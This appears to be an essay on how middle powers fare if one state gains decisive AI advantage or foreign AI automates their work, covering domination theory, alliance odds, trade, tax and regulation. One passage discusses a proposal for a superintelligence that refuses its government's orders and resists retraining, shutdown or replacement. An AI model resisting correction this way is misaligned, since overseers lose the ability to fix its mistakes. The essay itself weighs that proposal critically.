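The last loss is a say in decisions that nobody has faced yet, such as who may use resources in space, whether to build a dangerous new technology and what legal status AI systems should have. Today a country like Brazil has a modest influence over global rules through votes, alliances and its ability to withhold cooperation. If the dominant state could settle such questions alone, Brazilians might be richer and quite safe but have no part in the decisions, and they could not count on a chance to reopen them later.

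A benevolent dominant state could leave its neighbours' territory alone and share its wealth with them. Giving them back the power to resist it or take part in decisions would be harder, because it would stay dominant only as long as they lacked that power.

### Unchecked power or a fair bargain

The political philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of domination explains why a country loses something even if the dominant state is kind. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a person is dominated when someone else can interfere in their life at will, whether or not it ever happens. A slave with a gentle master may never receive a cruel order, but has to keep the master in a good mood. Pettit extended the idea to relations between states in *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010). On this view, a finance minister who drops a digital tax because the dominant state might dislike it has lost some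 freedom, even though nobody has made a threat.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, philosophers who have criticised Pettit, think that freedom depends on the probability of interference, so a state that is very unlikely to interfere takes away little of anyone's freedom, however powerful it is. This reply is persuasive for a stable arrangement with a good record, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage would be new. Its leaders would change, and nobody could predict with much confidence how their successors would behave over a century.

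The American political scientist David Lake takes a more favourable view of unequal power. In *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009), he describes relations between strong and weak states as a bargain. The dominant state provides order, for example by protecting others and keeping trade routes open, and weaker states give up some autonomy and accept its authority as legitimate. Lake finds that states under American authority spend less of their income on defence and trade more openly. They have often gained from the arrangement, which helps explain why so many want to keep it.

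A similar bargain already exists in AI. Chatham House describes how the United Arab Emirates gave up hopes of full technological independence in exchange for privileged access to American AI and large investments in data centres. It calls the country "a valued partner, not a vassal state", because the Emirates had capital, energy and a useful location to offer.

Lake's bargain also restrains the dominant state, which needs the other states' cooperation and may lose it by abusing its position. This gives weaker states an imperfect form of the check that Pettit asks for. ASI could remove that check, because a state that can make its own chips, run its own factories and win any war without allies no longer needs other states' consent. Rendall and colleagues write that such a state could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy". Lake would say that international relations already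 involve plenty of hierarchy, but he distinguishes authority, which the weaker party accepts, from coercion. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could rule by coercion alone.

### The Vassal's Wager

A middle power that expects one state to win the AI race might ally with a leading state, a strategy that *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) calls the Vassal's Wager. It hopes that its ally will win, keep control of its AI, avoid a major war and then respect the middle power's sovereignty. Leicht thinks that middle powers would have to choose a patron if the United States and China both shared their best models only with trusted partners.

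The wager succeeds only if all four conditions hold, so its chance of success is a product of probabilities. Each has to be conditional on the ones before it. The second, for instance, is the chance that the patron keeps control of its AI given that it wins. Nobody knows the true values, but invented ones show how the calculation works. Take 0.6 for winning, 0.8 for keeping control, 0.8 for avoiding a major war and 0.7 for respecting sovereignty:

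0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.27

An ally that thinks each condition more likely than not would still have only about a 27% chance of the outcome it wants.

| Condition | Invented value | Success if this value rises by 0.1 | What an ally can do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patron wins | 0.6 | 31% | Little, unless it supplies something scarce, such as chips |
| The patron keeps control of its AI | 0.8 | 30% | Contribute safety research and press for testing |
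| No major war | 0.8 | 30% | Mediate and refuse to support provocative steps |
| The patron respects sovereignty | 0.7 | 31% | Negotiate terms while the patron still needs help |

An improvement of 0.1 in any of the four helps an ally about equally, so an ally should work on whichever it can move most. For most allies that is probably the last, the patron's promises to them, because those depend at least partly on what the ally offers in return. Whether the patron wins, keeps control or avoids war depends mainly on its own developers, its generals and its rival. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* says that once the patron has won, the ally would have "absolutely no recourse". The ally therefore has to get as much as it can beforehand and find some way to make the promises last.

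Helping the patron win faster can also backfire. Suppose the ally's support raises the patron's chance of winning to 0.7, but the faster race lowers the chances of keeping control and of avoiding war to 0.7 each. The wager then succeeds 24% of the time, less often than before. An ally that supplies chips or diplomatic support could ask for safety measures in return, which might help the ally more than the patron's gratitude would.

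The 27% also doesn't reflect how much worse some failures are than others. The ally's people may still live comfortably if the patron wins and then bullies their country, but if the patron loses control of its AI, everyone may die, including people in countries that never made the wager.

### Rich citizens and a superintelligence that refuses

Davidson expects middle powers to fall far behind by default, but he does not think their citizens have to be poor or oppressed. They "could be very rich absolutely" and live without American interference even if their countries had little economic weight. In his 99% example, the United States could roughly double everyone else's income by giving away 1% of its output. But it could also easily stop giving, and those who rely on the money would have no way to object.

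He proposes that middle powers demand that the United States design its superintelligence to refuse any order to attack other countries or otherwise override their sovereignty. America could still grow as fast as it liked and protect itself. In the optimistic case, the United States would give up very little, since controlling other countries is not an important goal for it anyway. In return, other states would cooperate economically and would have no reason to attack American data centres or threaten nuclear war.

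Unlike a promise, such a machine would answer Pettit's objection, because the dominant state would no longer be free to interfere at will. But Davidson himself sees two serious problems with it.

The first is enforcement, because the limit binds only if the United States cannot remove it however hard it tries. The superintelligence would have to withstand attempts to retrain it or switch it off, new laws, a more powerful AI trained to replace it, and even a military attack on its data centres. The United States would in effect have to hand over military and political power to an AI permanently. Davidson concedes that this might seem insane to Americans. It might also worry the countries the limit was meant to protect, since they too would depend on an AI that nobody could correct if its designers had made a mistake.

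Verification is the second problem. Inspectors could perhaps confirm that developers had trained the AI to refuse, but they would also have to establish that no group of people, with the help of other AI systems, could overpower it. Davidson compares this to predicting "who would win this civil war", which is much harder than checking a technical property of a model.

The restriction would also be hard to word. A ban on helping with invasions is fairly clear, but a dominant state could do great harm through sanctions, cyberattacks or support for a friendly candidate in an election. If the AI refused to help with any of these, the United States would lose tools it uses today. If it refused to help only with invasions, the most likely forms of pressure would remain.

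Davidson thinks that, realistically, the United States would gradually hand more control to AI systems that refuse such orders, with no clear moment when people lost the ability to take it back. He advises middle powers to start while they still have influence. They could ask to see the documents that set out how AI systems used by the US government should behave, and argue that military AI should obey international law. Governments could make these modest demands even if they doubted that superintelligence was near. Meeting them would make abuse harder, but a determined government could still replace the AI.

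### Whether it matters who wins

For countries other than the United States and China, one winner may be much better than the other. Elections, courts and a free press can restrain a democratic government. Aschenbrenner imagines an American-led coalition offering even China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, so other countries might hope for at least as much.

The winning state's democratic restraints may not survive the race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that racing to build superintelligence would undermine liberal democracy, and Amadori and colleagues doubt that the winning state would necessarily remain internally stable. Even a healthy democracy answers to its own voters, so people in a country such as Peru would have no vote on how a dominant United States treated them.

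For many countries, existing disputes may matter more than the winner's constitution. Taiwan has good reason to fear a Chinese victory because Beijing claims the island. The Philippines has a maritime dispute with China and a defence treaty with the United States. Denmark's main ally, the United States, wants Greenland, which is part of the Danish kingdom. Uruguay has no comparable dispute with either country, so it may care less about which of them wins than about how strictly the winner limits its own power.

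Davidson adds that if any single winner's political system fails, the failure is global. On the other hand, he says, a world of several strong powers might have more wars and make it harder to stop the spread of biological weapons. This is the best case for accepting one dominant state, and it resembles Lake's argument about order. But it assumes that the dominant state will keep providing order once it no longer needs anyone's consent.

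In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse propose that the two leading states protect themselves by making a deal before they know who will win. Each would promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits, because a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources is worth more to it than a 20% chance of having everything. Once one side has won, it has no reason to offer such terms. A deal between Washington and Beijing would not automatically cover other countries, which would have to get themselves included while both sides were still unsure of winning.

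The choice between a patron and neutrality depends on how differently the two possible winners would treat a country. This example uses the invented values from the wager and assumes that one of the two states is certain to win and that the risks of war and of losing control are the same for both. An ally has a 70% chance of decent treatment if its patron wins but only, say, 20% if the rival does. Its overall chance of keeping its sovereignty is then 0.64 × (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2), or 32%. A neutral country with a 50% chance of decent treatment from either winner would have the same overall chance. Taiwan could hardly expect those odds from Beijing if it declared itself neutral, but Uruguay might do at least as well without a patron as with one.

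## What automation by foreign firms does to a national economy

In an automation future, no state subdues the others, so a country such as Portugal or the Philippines keeps its territory and its elections. But it can still lose income if foreign companies' AI systems take over work its people now do. Whether it does depends on the price of the AI, what the displaced workers do next, and whether the country's customers live at home or abroad.

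### Where the money goes

Suppose a Portuguese insurer pays its claims staff €100 million a year. It replaces all of them with an American AI system, which does the same work for an annual fee. The insurer's output stays the same. Portugal gains whatever the former staff produce in new jobs and loses the fee:

change in national income = value of the new work − fee paid abroad

The old wage bill doesn't affect the country's net gain or loss, because the insurer saves the €100 million that the workers lose, and both are Portuguese. If the new jobs are worth €60 million, a fee of €30 million leaves the country €30 million richer, while a fee of €90 million leaves it €30 million poorer.

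| € million a year | Fee of 30 | Fee of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the insurer's profit | +70 | +10 |
| Change in the workers' pay | −40 | −40 |
| Change in national income | +30 | −30 |
| Revenue from a 35% wage tax | 35 → 21 | 35 → 21 |

The insurer would accept either fee, because both are below €100 million. But Portugal loses at any fee above €60 million, so a decision that makes sense for the insurer can make the country poorer. This could not happen if the workers soon found jobs as valuable as their old ones. If they found no work, Portugal would lose at any fee.

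Competition may force the insurer to pass its savings on to customers. That money stays in the country only if the customers are Portuguese.

Exporting countries are worst off when a foreign customer automates the work. Suppose an American bank pays a call centre in Manila $100 million a year and then replaces it with AI. The Philippines doesn't pay for the AI, but it loses the $100 million and gets back only what the workers produce in new jobs. If that is $60 million a year, the country is $40 million a year poorer, whatever the AI costs.

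At either fee, the Portuguese treasury's revenue from these workers falls from €35 million to €21 million, just as some of them claim unemployment benefit. At the lower fee, a 20% tax on the insurer's extra profit of €70 million would replace the missing €14 million. At the higher fee, the extra profit is only €10 million, so even a 100% tax would not cover the loss. The government would have to tax something else, such as land, consumption or the AI company's local sales.

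In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), Korinek and Stiglitz point out that automation shrinks tax revenue from labour just when governments need more money for redistribution. They favour taxes on land and on the monopoly profits of digital companies, which they think do little harm to the economy. Most rich countries would have to rebuild their tax systems to rely on company profits, because corporate taxes supplied only 11.5% of the average OECD member's revenue in 2022 (Drago and Laine, *The Intelligence Curse*, 2025).

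### What sets the fee

The insurer will not pay more than the AI saves it, and the developer will not accept less than the cost of running the system. Between these limits, the fee depends mainly on the insurer's alternatives. Two developers with equally good systems will undercut each other. An open-weight model also holds the price down. If the insurer could run one for €20 million a year, and the frontier system's greater accuracy were worth another €15 million, the developer could charge at most €35 million. The smaller this frontier premium is, the less a foreign developer can charge. But even if the insurer chose the open-weight model, part of the €20 million may go abroad, since American companies own most of the world's data-centre chips.

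Much of the value of AI also depends on things that AI companies don't own. A better design for a gearbox is worth little without a factory to make it. Tom Davidson of Forethought lists factories, physical labour, expert know-how, relationships with suppliers and trusted brands as complementary inputs, and their owners can demand a share of the gains. He gives two conditions under which countries outside the United States would keep a significant part of the economic surplus from AI:

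- AI companies do not capture most of the surplus. Producers of general-purpose technologies have often captured only a small fraction, and several developers with similar products might compete on price.
- Most of the surplus arises outside the United States, because most of the complementary inputs are there.

Other countries' share of the surplus is the share that AI companies don't take, multiplied by the fraction of that remainder that arises outside the United States. If AI companies took 20% of the surplus, and three quarters of the remainder arose outside the United States, other countries would receive 60% of the total. If the two conditions only just held, with both fractions slightly over half, other countries would receive slightly over a quarter.

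Extra profit also doesn't always go to the country where it is earned. If American shareholders own a factory in Slovakia, its extra profit is American income. Some inputs on Davidson's list may not stay scarce. AI systems can acquire expert know-how, though a trusted brand or a working factory takes longer to replace. AI companies could also enter other industries, as Drago and Laine expect them to try. An AI company that sold insurance directly to Portuguese households would not need to share anything with a Portuguese insurer.

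Several AI developers now compete, and open-weight models follow a few months behind, so AI fees for ordinary office work should stay well below the wages they replace. This would change if one company pulled far ahead.

### Growing richer while losing weight

A country can gain from every AI system it buys and still fall behind the leading economies because they grow much faster. Leicht calls this position the "permanent periphery". He assumes that AI keeps improving quickly and that American developers collect most of the gains. A country on the periphery still has skilled workers, factories and rising living standards. Leicht says industry insiders treat 5% annual growth as a minimum for the American economy. At that rate, it would be 165% larger after 20 years, while the economy of a country growing at 2% would be 49% larger. The slower-growing economy would have shrunk by 44% relative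 to the American one, despite growing every year.

Staying out of the AI economy does not prevent this. A Japanese machine maker that uses no AI still has to compete with foreign companies that use it to design and produce more cheaply. Leicht expects the income from goods such as Japanese machines and Milanese suits to buy a shrinking share of what the rest of the world produces.

He thinks governments will be tempted to respond with protectionism, which would make the decline worse. They might first require public offices to buy domestic AI, then put up barriers against American systems. Domestic companies would then have to use weaker AI than their foreign competitors, a handicap like the high energy prices that already burden manufacturers in many countries. Once they could no longer sell at world prices, they would need protection too, and so would the companies that bought from them.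 Each round of protection would make it more painful to open the economy again. The country would also have little to offer the leading states, which have no use for a second-best AI industry.

Leicht would rather middle powers pay for access to frontier AI and make their labour markets more flexible. He points to Denmark, where companies can dismiss workers fairly easily but the state pays generous temporary benefits and retrains people. In the Portuguese example, good retraining would increase the value of the new work, which would help whatever the fee. He also advises countries to specialise in what will stay scarce when intelligence is cheap. This might be chipmaking equipment, precision manufacturing, drug production, or services such as tourism and healthcare that do not get much cheaper as other industries become more efficient. He admits that none of these positions is permanent.

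### When protection might work

The insurer's choice is an argument for some protection. At fees between €60 million and €100 million, the company gains from automating and the country loses, so a government that stopped or delayed the switch would raise national income. Delay could also give the workers time to train for better jobs. Korinek and Stiglitz write that during the Industrial Revolution, life expectancy at first fell and many people in British cities lived worse than rural people had before, partly because schools, sanitation and labour laws took a long time to arrive.

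South Korea is the best-known historical case. Half a century ago, advisers told its government that the country's comparative advantage was growing rice. The government chose industrial policy instead, reasoning that nobody had ever become rich by growing rice. Korinek and Stiglitz use the case to distinguish what a country does best today from what it could learn to do best. A government could make the same argument for supporting its own AI developer. Even a mediocre domestic model might be worth some subsidy if it stopped foreign developers from raising their prices.

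Leicht answers that South Korea and Taiwan protected their industries to re-enter world markets, and that they were growing faster than the countries they meant to compete with. They had young, ambitious populations and plenty of existing technology to copy. Most middle powers today have ageing populations and would be trying to catch up with an industry that moves faster than they do. He also cites the Latin American countries that tried to isolate their economies in the 1970s and soon failed.

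This is a strong objection to shutting out foreign AI for years, but a weaker one to slowing dismissals. A law that makes companies give a year's notice before replacing a department still lets them use the best model. It would make the most sense for services sold at home, where the displaced workers have poor prospects and the fee is high. It does little for exporters, because no Portuguese law can stop a customer in Chicago from buying a cheaper product. If the fee is only €30 million, each year of delay costs the country €30 million.

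### Poorer countries and the value of cheap labour

Many poor countries have grown by selling the work of people who accept low wages. Korinek and Stiglitz show how AI could make such a country poorer even while it makes the world richer. In their simplest model, the world produces output *Y* from capital *K* and labour *L*:

Y = K^α × L^(1−α)

Here α is the share of world income that goes to the owners of capital, and workers receive the rest. The developing country has no capital, only labour, which it uses to make simple goods for export. A new technology then lets capital do tasks that workers used to do, which raises α. This pushes wages up by increasing total output, but also pushes them down by shrinking workers' share of it.

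Suppose the world has two units of capital for each unit of labour, and α rises from 0.3 to 0.4. Output grows by 7%, but wages fall by 8%, and the developing country's whole income falls with them. With more than about 4.7 units of capital per unit of labour, the same change would raise wages, because labour would be scarcer and saving it worth more.

The loss may not last, because higher returns encourage people to invest, and in this model the additional capital eventually leaves workers better off than before. But if production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, its owners may collect the gains and wages may stay down. Countries that own such resources may still lose out, since AI may help companies use less oil or metal.

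When the winners and losers from automation live in the same country, its government can tax the winners to compensate the losers. No institution does this between countries on a large scale. A textile worker in Bangladesh has no claim on the profits of an American company that makes the worker's job obsolete.

In the longer term, poorer countries lose a way to develop. In East Asia, low wages attracted factories, exports paid for foreign machinery, and workers and managers learned to make more complicated things. If a garment worker costs $1 an hour in one country and $20 in another, buyers will accept long shipping times to use the cheaper worker. But if a machine does the job for 50 cents an hour in either country, the factory might as well be close to its customers. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that labour-intensive manufacturing will no longer be enough as a development strategy. They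 suggest a mix of policies, including using AI to improve farming and services. They also think China has already developed far enough to be among the winners.

When Korinek and Stiglitz wrote in 2021, most people expected factory robots to be the main threat, but generative AI reached office work first. In the foreword to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, the bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, warns that generative AI could close off a promising route to middle-class employment by threatening call centres and entry-level jobs in software, finance and business services.

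### Services in India and the Philippines

India and the Philippines have the most to lose from automation by foreign firms, but so far the evidence does not show a collapse in either. According to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, the parts of South Asia's economy most exposed to AI are attracting more international partnerships and becoming more integrated into global supply chains. This suggests that foreign clients still want to work with Indian companies, though partnerships can grow while employing fewer people. Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest IT company, announced in 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2% of its workforce. Its chief executive blamed a skills mismatch and denied that AI was the reason.

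Cheaper programming could also increase the demand for programmers, because companies may order so much more software that they need additional staff. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that the number of software developers employed in the United States rose by 8.5% in 2025, to a record 2.2 million, even as AI tools wrote far more code. This is encouraging for India only if some of the additional work goes there, and an American company whose developers have become twice as productive might stop sending work to Bangalore.

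The Philippines depends heavily on call centres. By the industry's count, outsourcing employed about 1.8 million Filipinos in 2024 and earned about $38 billion, roughly 8% of national output. Many of its customers are American companies that could automate the work themselves. If they did, the Philippines would lose the revenue and receive none of the savings. The industry was still adding jobs in 2024, but that growth came before the AI systems of 2026 and is weak evidence of what will happen to those jobs now.

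### Exposure and adoption by national income

Exposure studies estimate how many jobs AI could affect. They typically break each occupation into tasks, assess which tasks AI could perform, and count the people working in each occupation. Dawn's *Study highlights uneven global impact of generative artificial intelligence on jobs* (2026) describes one by the International Labour Organization and the World Bank that covers 135 countries and about two thirds of the world's employment.

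The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) puts 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation by generative AI, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. The gap is much smaller for jobs that AI could make considerably more productive, at 16.2% and 18.7% respectively, according to Himal Press' *AI puts more jobs at risk in rich countries than developing ones* (2026). Gill's foreword puts the automation figures higher, at less than a tenth of jobs in developing economies and more than a third in rich ones, presumably because it counts exposure more broadly. Rich countries are at greater risk by both measures, mainly because far more people in poor countries farm or run small businesses.

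These averages can make a poor country look safer than it is. Outsourcing provides fewer than one in 20 jobs in the Philippines, but it brings in a large share of the foreign currency that pays for imports. The studies measure what work AI could do, but companies may take years to automate that work, or may never find it worthwhile where wages are very low.

For many poor countries, the main effect of AI might be to supply expertise that they lack. The Portuguese example assumed that output stays the same, but when a nurse in a village without a doctor starts using a diagnostic tool, the village gets more care and loses no medical jobs. Gill reports that AI imaging in Bangladesh increased the number of patients screened daily for diabetic eye disease by 40%. In Ghana, a text-message maths tutor produced nearly a year's worth of learning for as little as $5 per student. Tools built elsewhere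 can also fail. Gill describes a medical AI used in Nigeria that was trained on data from rich countries and recommended more lab tests than made sense there.

People have to use AI to benefit from it, and adoption is lower in poorer countries. Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide used a generative AI product in the second quarter of 2026, according to a Chinese news summary of its latest update, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

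| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| Gap in percentage points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| North as a multiple of South | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.78 |

Microsoft emphasises that the gap is widening, which is true in percentage points. The relative gap has hardly changed, because use grew by about a quarter in both groups over the period.

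Internet access explains much of the gap. About 90% of people in the North are online, compared with 66% in the South. Among people who are online, roughly 31% in the North and 23% in the South use generative AI. If 90% of people in the South had been online and 23% of them had used generative AI, the South's overall rate in the first quarter would have been about 21% rather than 15.4%, closing nearly half the gap. Language also matters. Use in South Korea rose from 30.7% in late 2025 to 40.6% by the middle of 2026, and Microsoft attributes an earlier surge there to GPT-5's much better Korean. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* finds lower use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose languages have little training data, even after adjusting for income and internet access.

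Microsoft bases its estimates on anonymous data about how people use its products, adjusted for device ownership, internet access and population. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China. The measure also counts someone who asked a chatbot one question the same as someone who works with it all day.

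Anthropic's *Economic Research* finds a similar link between wealth and use of its own AI, Claude. Income per person that is 1% higher goes with 0.7% higher use, so a country half as rich as another would use Claude about 38% less. But Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, reanalysed the company's data and found that the link does not hold for middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. Policy may therefore matter more in these countries than the overall pattern suggests. Claude is also only one product, and its users may not be typical.

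Companies' use of AI is probably a better guide to its economic effects. The World Bank finds that about 23% of formal companies in India use some form of AI, compared with 43% in the United States, and that the gap is larger for advanced uses. Poor electricity supply, slow broadband and low adult literacy hold Indian companies back. Sub-Saharan Africa has 18% of the world's people but 0.6% of its data-centre capacity, and 900 million of its people are offline. Such a region may lose few jobs to AI in the next few years, but it may also gain little while its competitors become more productive.

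### Countries whose labour nobody needs

Drago and Laine's "intelligence curse" describes rulers who can live off AI and so lose their reason to invest in ordinary people. In their account, powerful organisations look after people because people bring in money and because they can threaten the organisation's hold on power, for example by voting or rebelling. A similar argument applies to countries. Foreign workers can bring in money for an American company, but they cannot vote in American elections, so if AI replaces their labour, their country loses its main source of influence.

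Today, a serious trade dispute between the Philippines and the United States could disrupt the customer service that large American banks get from Philippine call centers, so those banks have some reason to ask their government for restraint. Once AI answers the calls, a dispute would no longer disrupt that service, and the banks would lose that reason.

The effect in such a country would differ from the one Drago and Laine describe, because the profits from AI go abroad and its rulers may not be able to live off them. The government would still depend on taxes from its own people, so they would keep their bargaining power at home, but it would have less to give them. A state that hosts large data centres for foreign companies might be more like an oil state, with rents for the rulers and few jobs for anyone else.

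In resource-rich states, institutions and politics seem to matter as much as the source of income. *The Intelligence Curse* compares Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to nine in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, the political scientists who made the comparison, argue that rulers share more when they face a credible threat of revolt. Norway did well because it was a stable democracy with an honest bureaucracy before it found oil. Countries have no shared democracy to play this role between them, so a weaker country has to rely on having something that others need.

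The argument is strongest if AI can replace nearly all labour, and the World Bank's estimate of 4.5% of jobs in developing countries is far below that. While computing power is scarce, even very capable AI might leave work for people, because companies would use AI where it was worth most and hire people for the rest, though perhaps at low wages. Countries also sell things other than labour, and Drago and Laine expect land, energy, manufacturing hubs and data centres to remain valuable. Chile would still have copper, and Germany would still have factories that AI companies need. A country that mainly exports office work would have to develop a comparable resource or industry while those exports can still fund it.

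## Leverage over the firms that sell automation

A government that wants a larger share of the gains from foreign AI can set terms for access to its country's customers. A company that rejects those terms gives up its profit in that country. How much the government can demand depends on the size of that profit and on how the company's home government responds.

### When a firm accepts a country's terms

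A company will normally stay in a market if its profit there exceeds the cost of complying with the country's terms. Suppose an American developer sells €10 billion of AI services a year in one country and keeps 30%, or €3 billion, after paying to serve those customers. A 5% levy on sales would cost it €500 million. It would still earn €2.5 billion by staying and nothing by leaving, so the levy would not drive it out. Even a 25% levy would not, because the company would still earn €500 million. The billions it spent on training its models don't affect the decision, because it would not get them back by leaving.

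A shortage of chips weakens the country's bargaining position. If the developer could earn €2.7 billion by using the same chips for customers elsewhere, it gains only €300 million by staying. A levy of €500 million would then make it leave or, more likely, serve fewer people.

Small countries have a further problem because many demands, unlike a levy, cost a developer the same however little it sells there. Suppose a country requires its own safety tests, which cost each developer €50 million a year. A developer earning €3 billion there would hardly notice, but one earning €30 million would leave. Leicht warns that AI companies may not offer their full range of products in a country without a profitable sector that uses AI, especially if local rules add to their costs. A small country can reduce this risk by accepting tests that the developer has already passed for a larger market.

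Companies can also withdraw one product and keep selling the rest. Canada's Online News Act of 2023 required large platforms to pay news publishers. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, but Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada and kept selling ads there. A company may refuse a demand it could easily afford to keep other countries from making the same one. If ten markets of the same size adopted the 5% levy, it would cost the developer €5 billion a year.

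### Retaliation by the home government

Instead of paying or leaving, the developer can ask its own government to object. *Big tech sent a wish list to U.S. trade negotiators* (Collins, 2026) reports that an industry group representing Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta raised Canada's news and streaming laws with American negotiators. Such lobbying costs a company far less than €500 million a year.

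The country then has to weigh the levy's revenue against the damage from retaliation. If American tariffs would cost it €5 billion a year, a levy that raises €500 million a year is worth having only if the chance of retaliation is below 10%.

Canada's digital services tax failed this test. It took 3% of large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users, and the country's Parliamentary Budget Officer expected it to raise C$7.2 billion over five years. The companies stayed, but on 27 June 2025, three days before the first payment was due, President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax. Canada withdrew it two days later. Canada was selling about C$550 billion of goods a year to the United States, so losing a quarter of 1% of those exports would have cost about as much as the tax was expected to raise in a year.

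The talks resumed, but Canada got little else. In July 2026, the top American trade official said the administration would give Canada no credit for its concessions, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada's concessions have meant little to Trump administration* (2026). That month Trump ordered new tariffs, this time over alcohol, cars and dairy, according to AFP's *Canada seeks to avert new US tariffs as deadline looms* (2026). The talks collapsed in August, and Canada announced its own tariffs on C$27.6 billion of goods.

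Law360's *Canada To Hit US With Retaliatory Tariffs, 'Dollar For Dollar'* puts the tariff rates at up to 50%. Some Canadian politicians now want the digital tax back (Collins, 2026, *Culture change*), although Trump's trade representative has since said that a deal is close (Global News, *‘We are close,’ to deal with Canada, Trump’s trade representative says*). This suggests that a country should get a written commitment before it gives up a tax. It doesn't prove that Canada should have kept the tax, since Washington might have imposed harsher tariffs sooner.

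The global minimum tax shows that even a large coalition can give way to American pressure. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 that large multinationals should pay at least 15% tax on their profits wherever they book them. If a company paid less in one country, its home country could collect the difference, and if the home country did not, other countries where the company operated could. In 2025, Congress considered a bill that would have raised taxes on investors from countries that applied such charges to American companies. The other G7 governments agreed in June to exempt multinationals with an American parent from both charges, and Congress dropped the measure. The wider coalition adopted the exemption in January 2026. A country can still top up the tax on profits that American companies book there to the 15% minimum. This helps Ireland, where many of these companies book profits,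 more than Portugal, where they mainly have customers.

The European Union has held out better. In 2025 it fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under its Digital Markets Act, and Google €2.95 billion in a separate competition case. Trump threatened retaliation, but the Commission did not withdraw the fines and the companies stayed. In June 2026 he threatened an immediate 100% tariff on the exports of any country that taxes American digital companies (CBS News, *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*). Stan's *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* (2026) reports that the threat came a day after the EU had ratified a trade deal with the United States, and that Brussels did not give way. In late November, European leaders were open to a fight over a digital tax, according to a Politico report cited in Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'*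 (2026).

Size helps explain the difference. The United States buys about three quarters of Canada's goods exports but only about a fifth of what the EU sells outside the bloc. In all these disputes, the companies wanted to keep the market, and the outcome depended on how much their home government could hurt the country.

### Taxes and conditions on market access

Most digital services taxes cover advertising, online marketplaces and social media, so a government would have to rewrite them to include AI subscriptions. It would also have to consider whether local customers would end up paying the tax. Google added surcharges to advertisers' bills in several countries with such taxes, which moved much of the cost to local businesses. An AI company could do the same if its customers had no good alternative, such as an open-weight model.

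Governments can also make market access conditional on a company's behavior. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI switched ChatGPT off in the country. OpenAI restored it about four weeks later, with clearer privacy information and a way for users to object to the use of their data. These changes cost OpenAI little, so the case is weak evidence of how it would respond to an expensive demand.

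Tom Davidson of Forethought advises middle powers to insist on the same commercial terms that American companies get. A developer might accept this readily when it has spare capacity. In a shortage, equal treatment would mean taking chips away from American customers, and the US government might not allow it.

### What twenty jurisdictions have adopted

A government can also require developers to test their models and report accidents. Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills of their 20 jurisdictions for provisions on assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. By 30 July 2026 they had found 382 provisions in 101 documents, but only 85 (22%) were in binding law. The EU and Brazil accounted for more than half of the binding provisions. Ten jurisdictions had none of their own,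 though EU law applies in two of them, France and Germany.

| Jurisdictions | Main approach to testing models |
|---|---|
| European Union | Developers of the most capable models must test them and can face fines |
| United Kingdom, Japan, Canada | The state does the testing, and developers take part by agreement |
| Singapore, India | The government publishes test methods that nobody has to use |
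| Australia, United Arab Emirates | Public buyers and existing regulators set conditions for the organisations they deal with |
| Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria | Bills would bind developers, but none has passed |
| Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan | No rules on testing general-purpose models |

South Korea is harder to classify. In their detailed findings, Schwab and colleagues say its 2025 Framework Act imposes a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models, but in their abstract they name only the EU as imposing one. The two laws also cover different models. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, although the developer can contest this. Korea's threshold is 10^26, and a model must also be state of the art and meet a test of severity.

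Among the 20 jurisdictions, only the EU legally requires developers to report serious incidents. Eleven have a body that evaluates AI models, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, has no power to make a developer change a model it finds dangerous.

The EU's penalties are large enough to affect whether selling there is worthwhile. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide sales. For a company with €100 billion in sales, the maximum fine would be €3 billion, equal to the annual profit in the earlier example.

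It is less clear how much compliance changes the models themselves. Schwab and colleagues describe two views. In the first, a developer can sell the same model everywhere and just give Europeans more paperwork, which costs little. In the second, the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and making a separate version for each market would be too expensive, so the companies that signed the code will follow it worldwide. If the second view is right, European rules also protect people in Peru, but they give the US government more reason to object.

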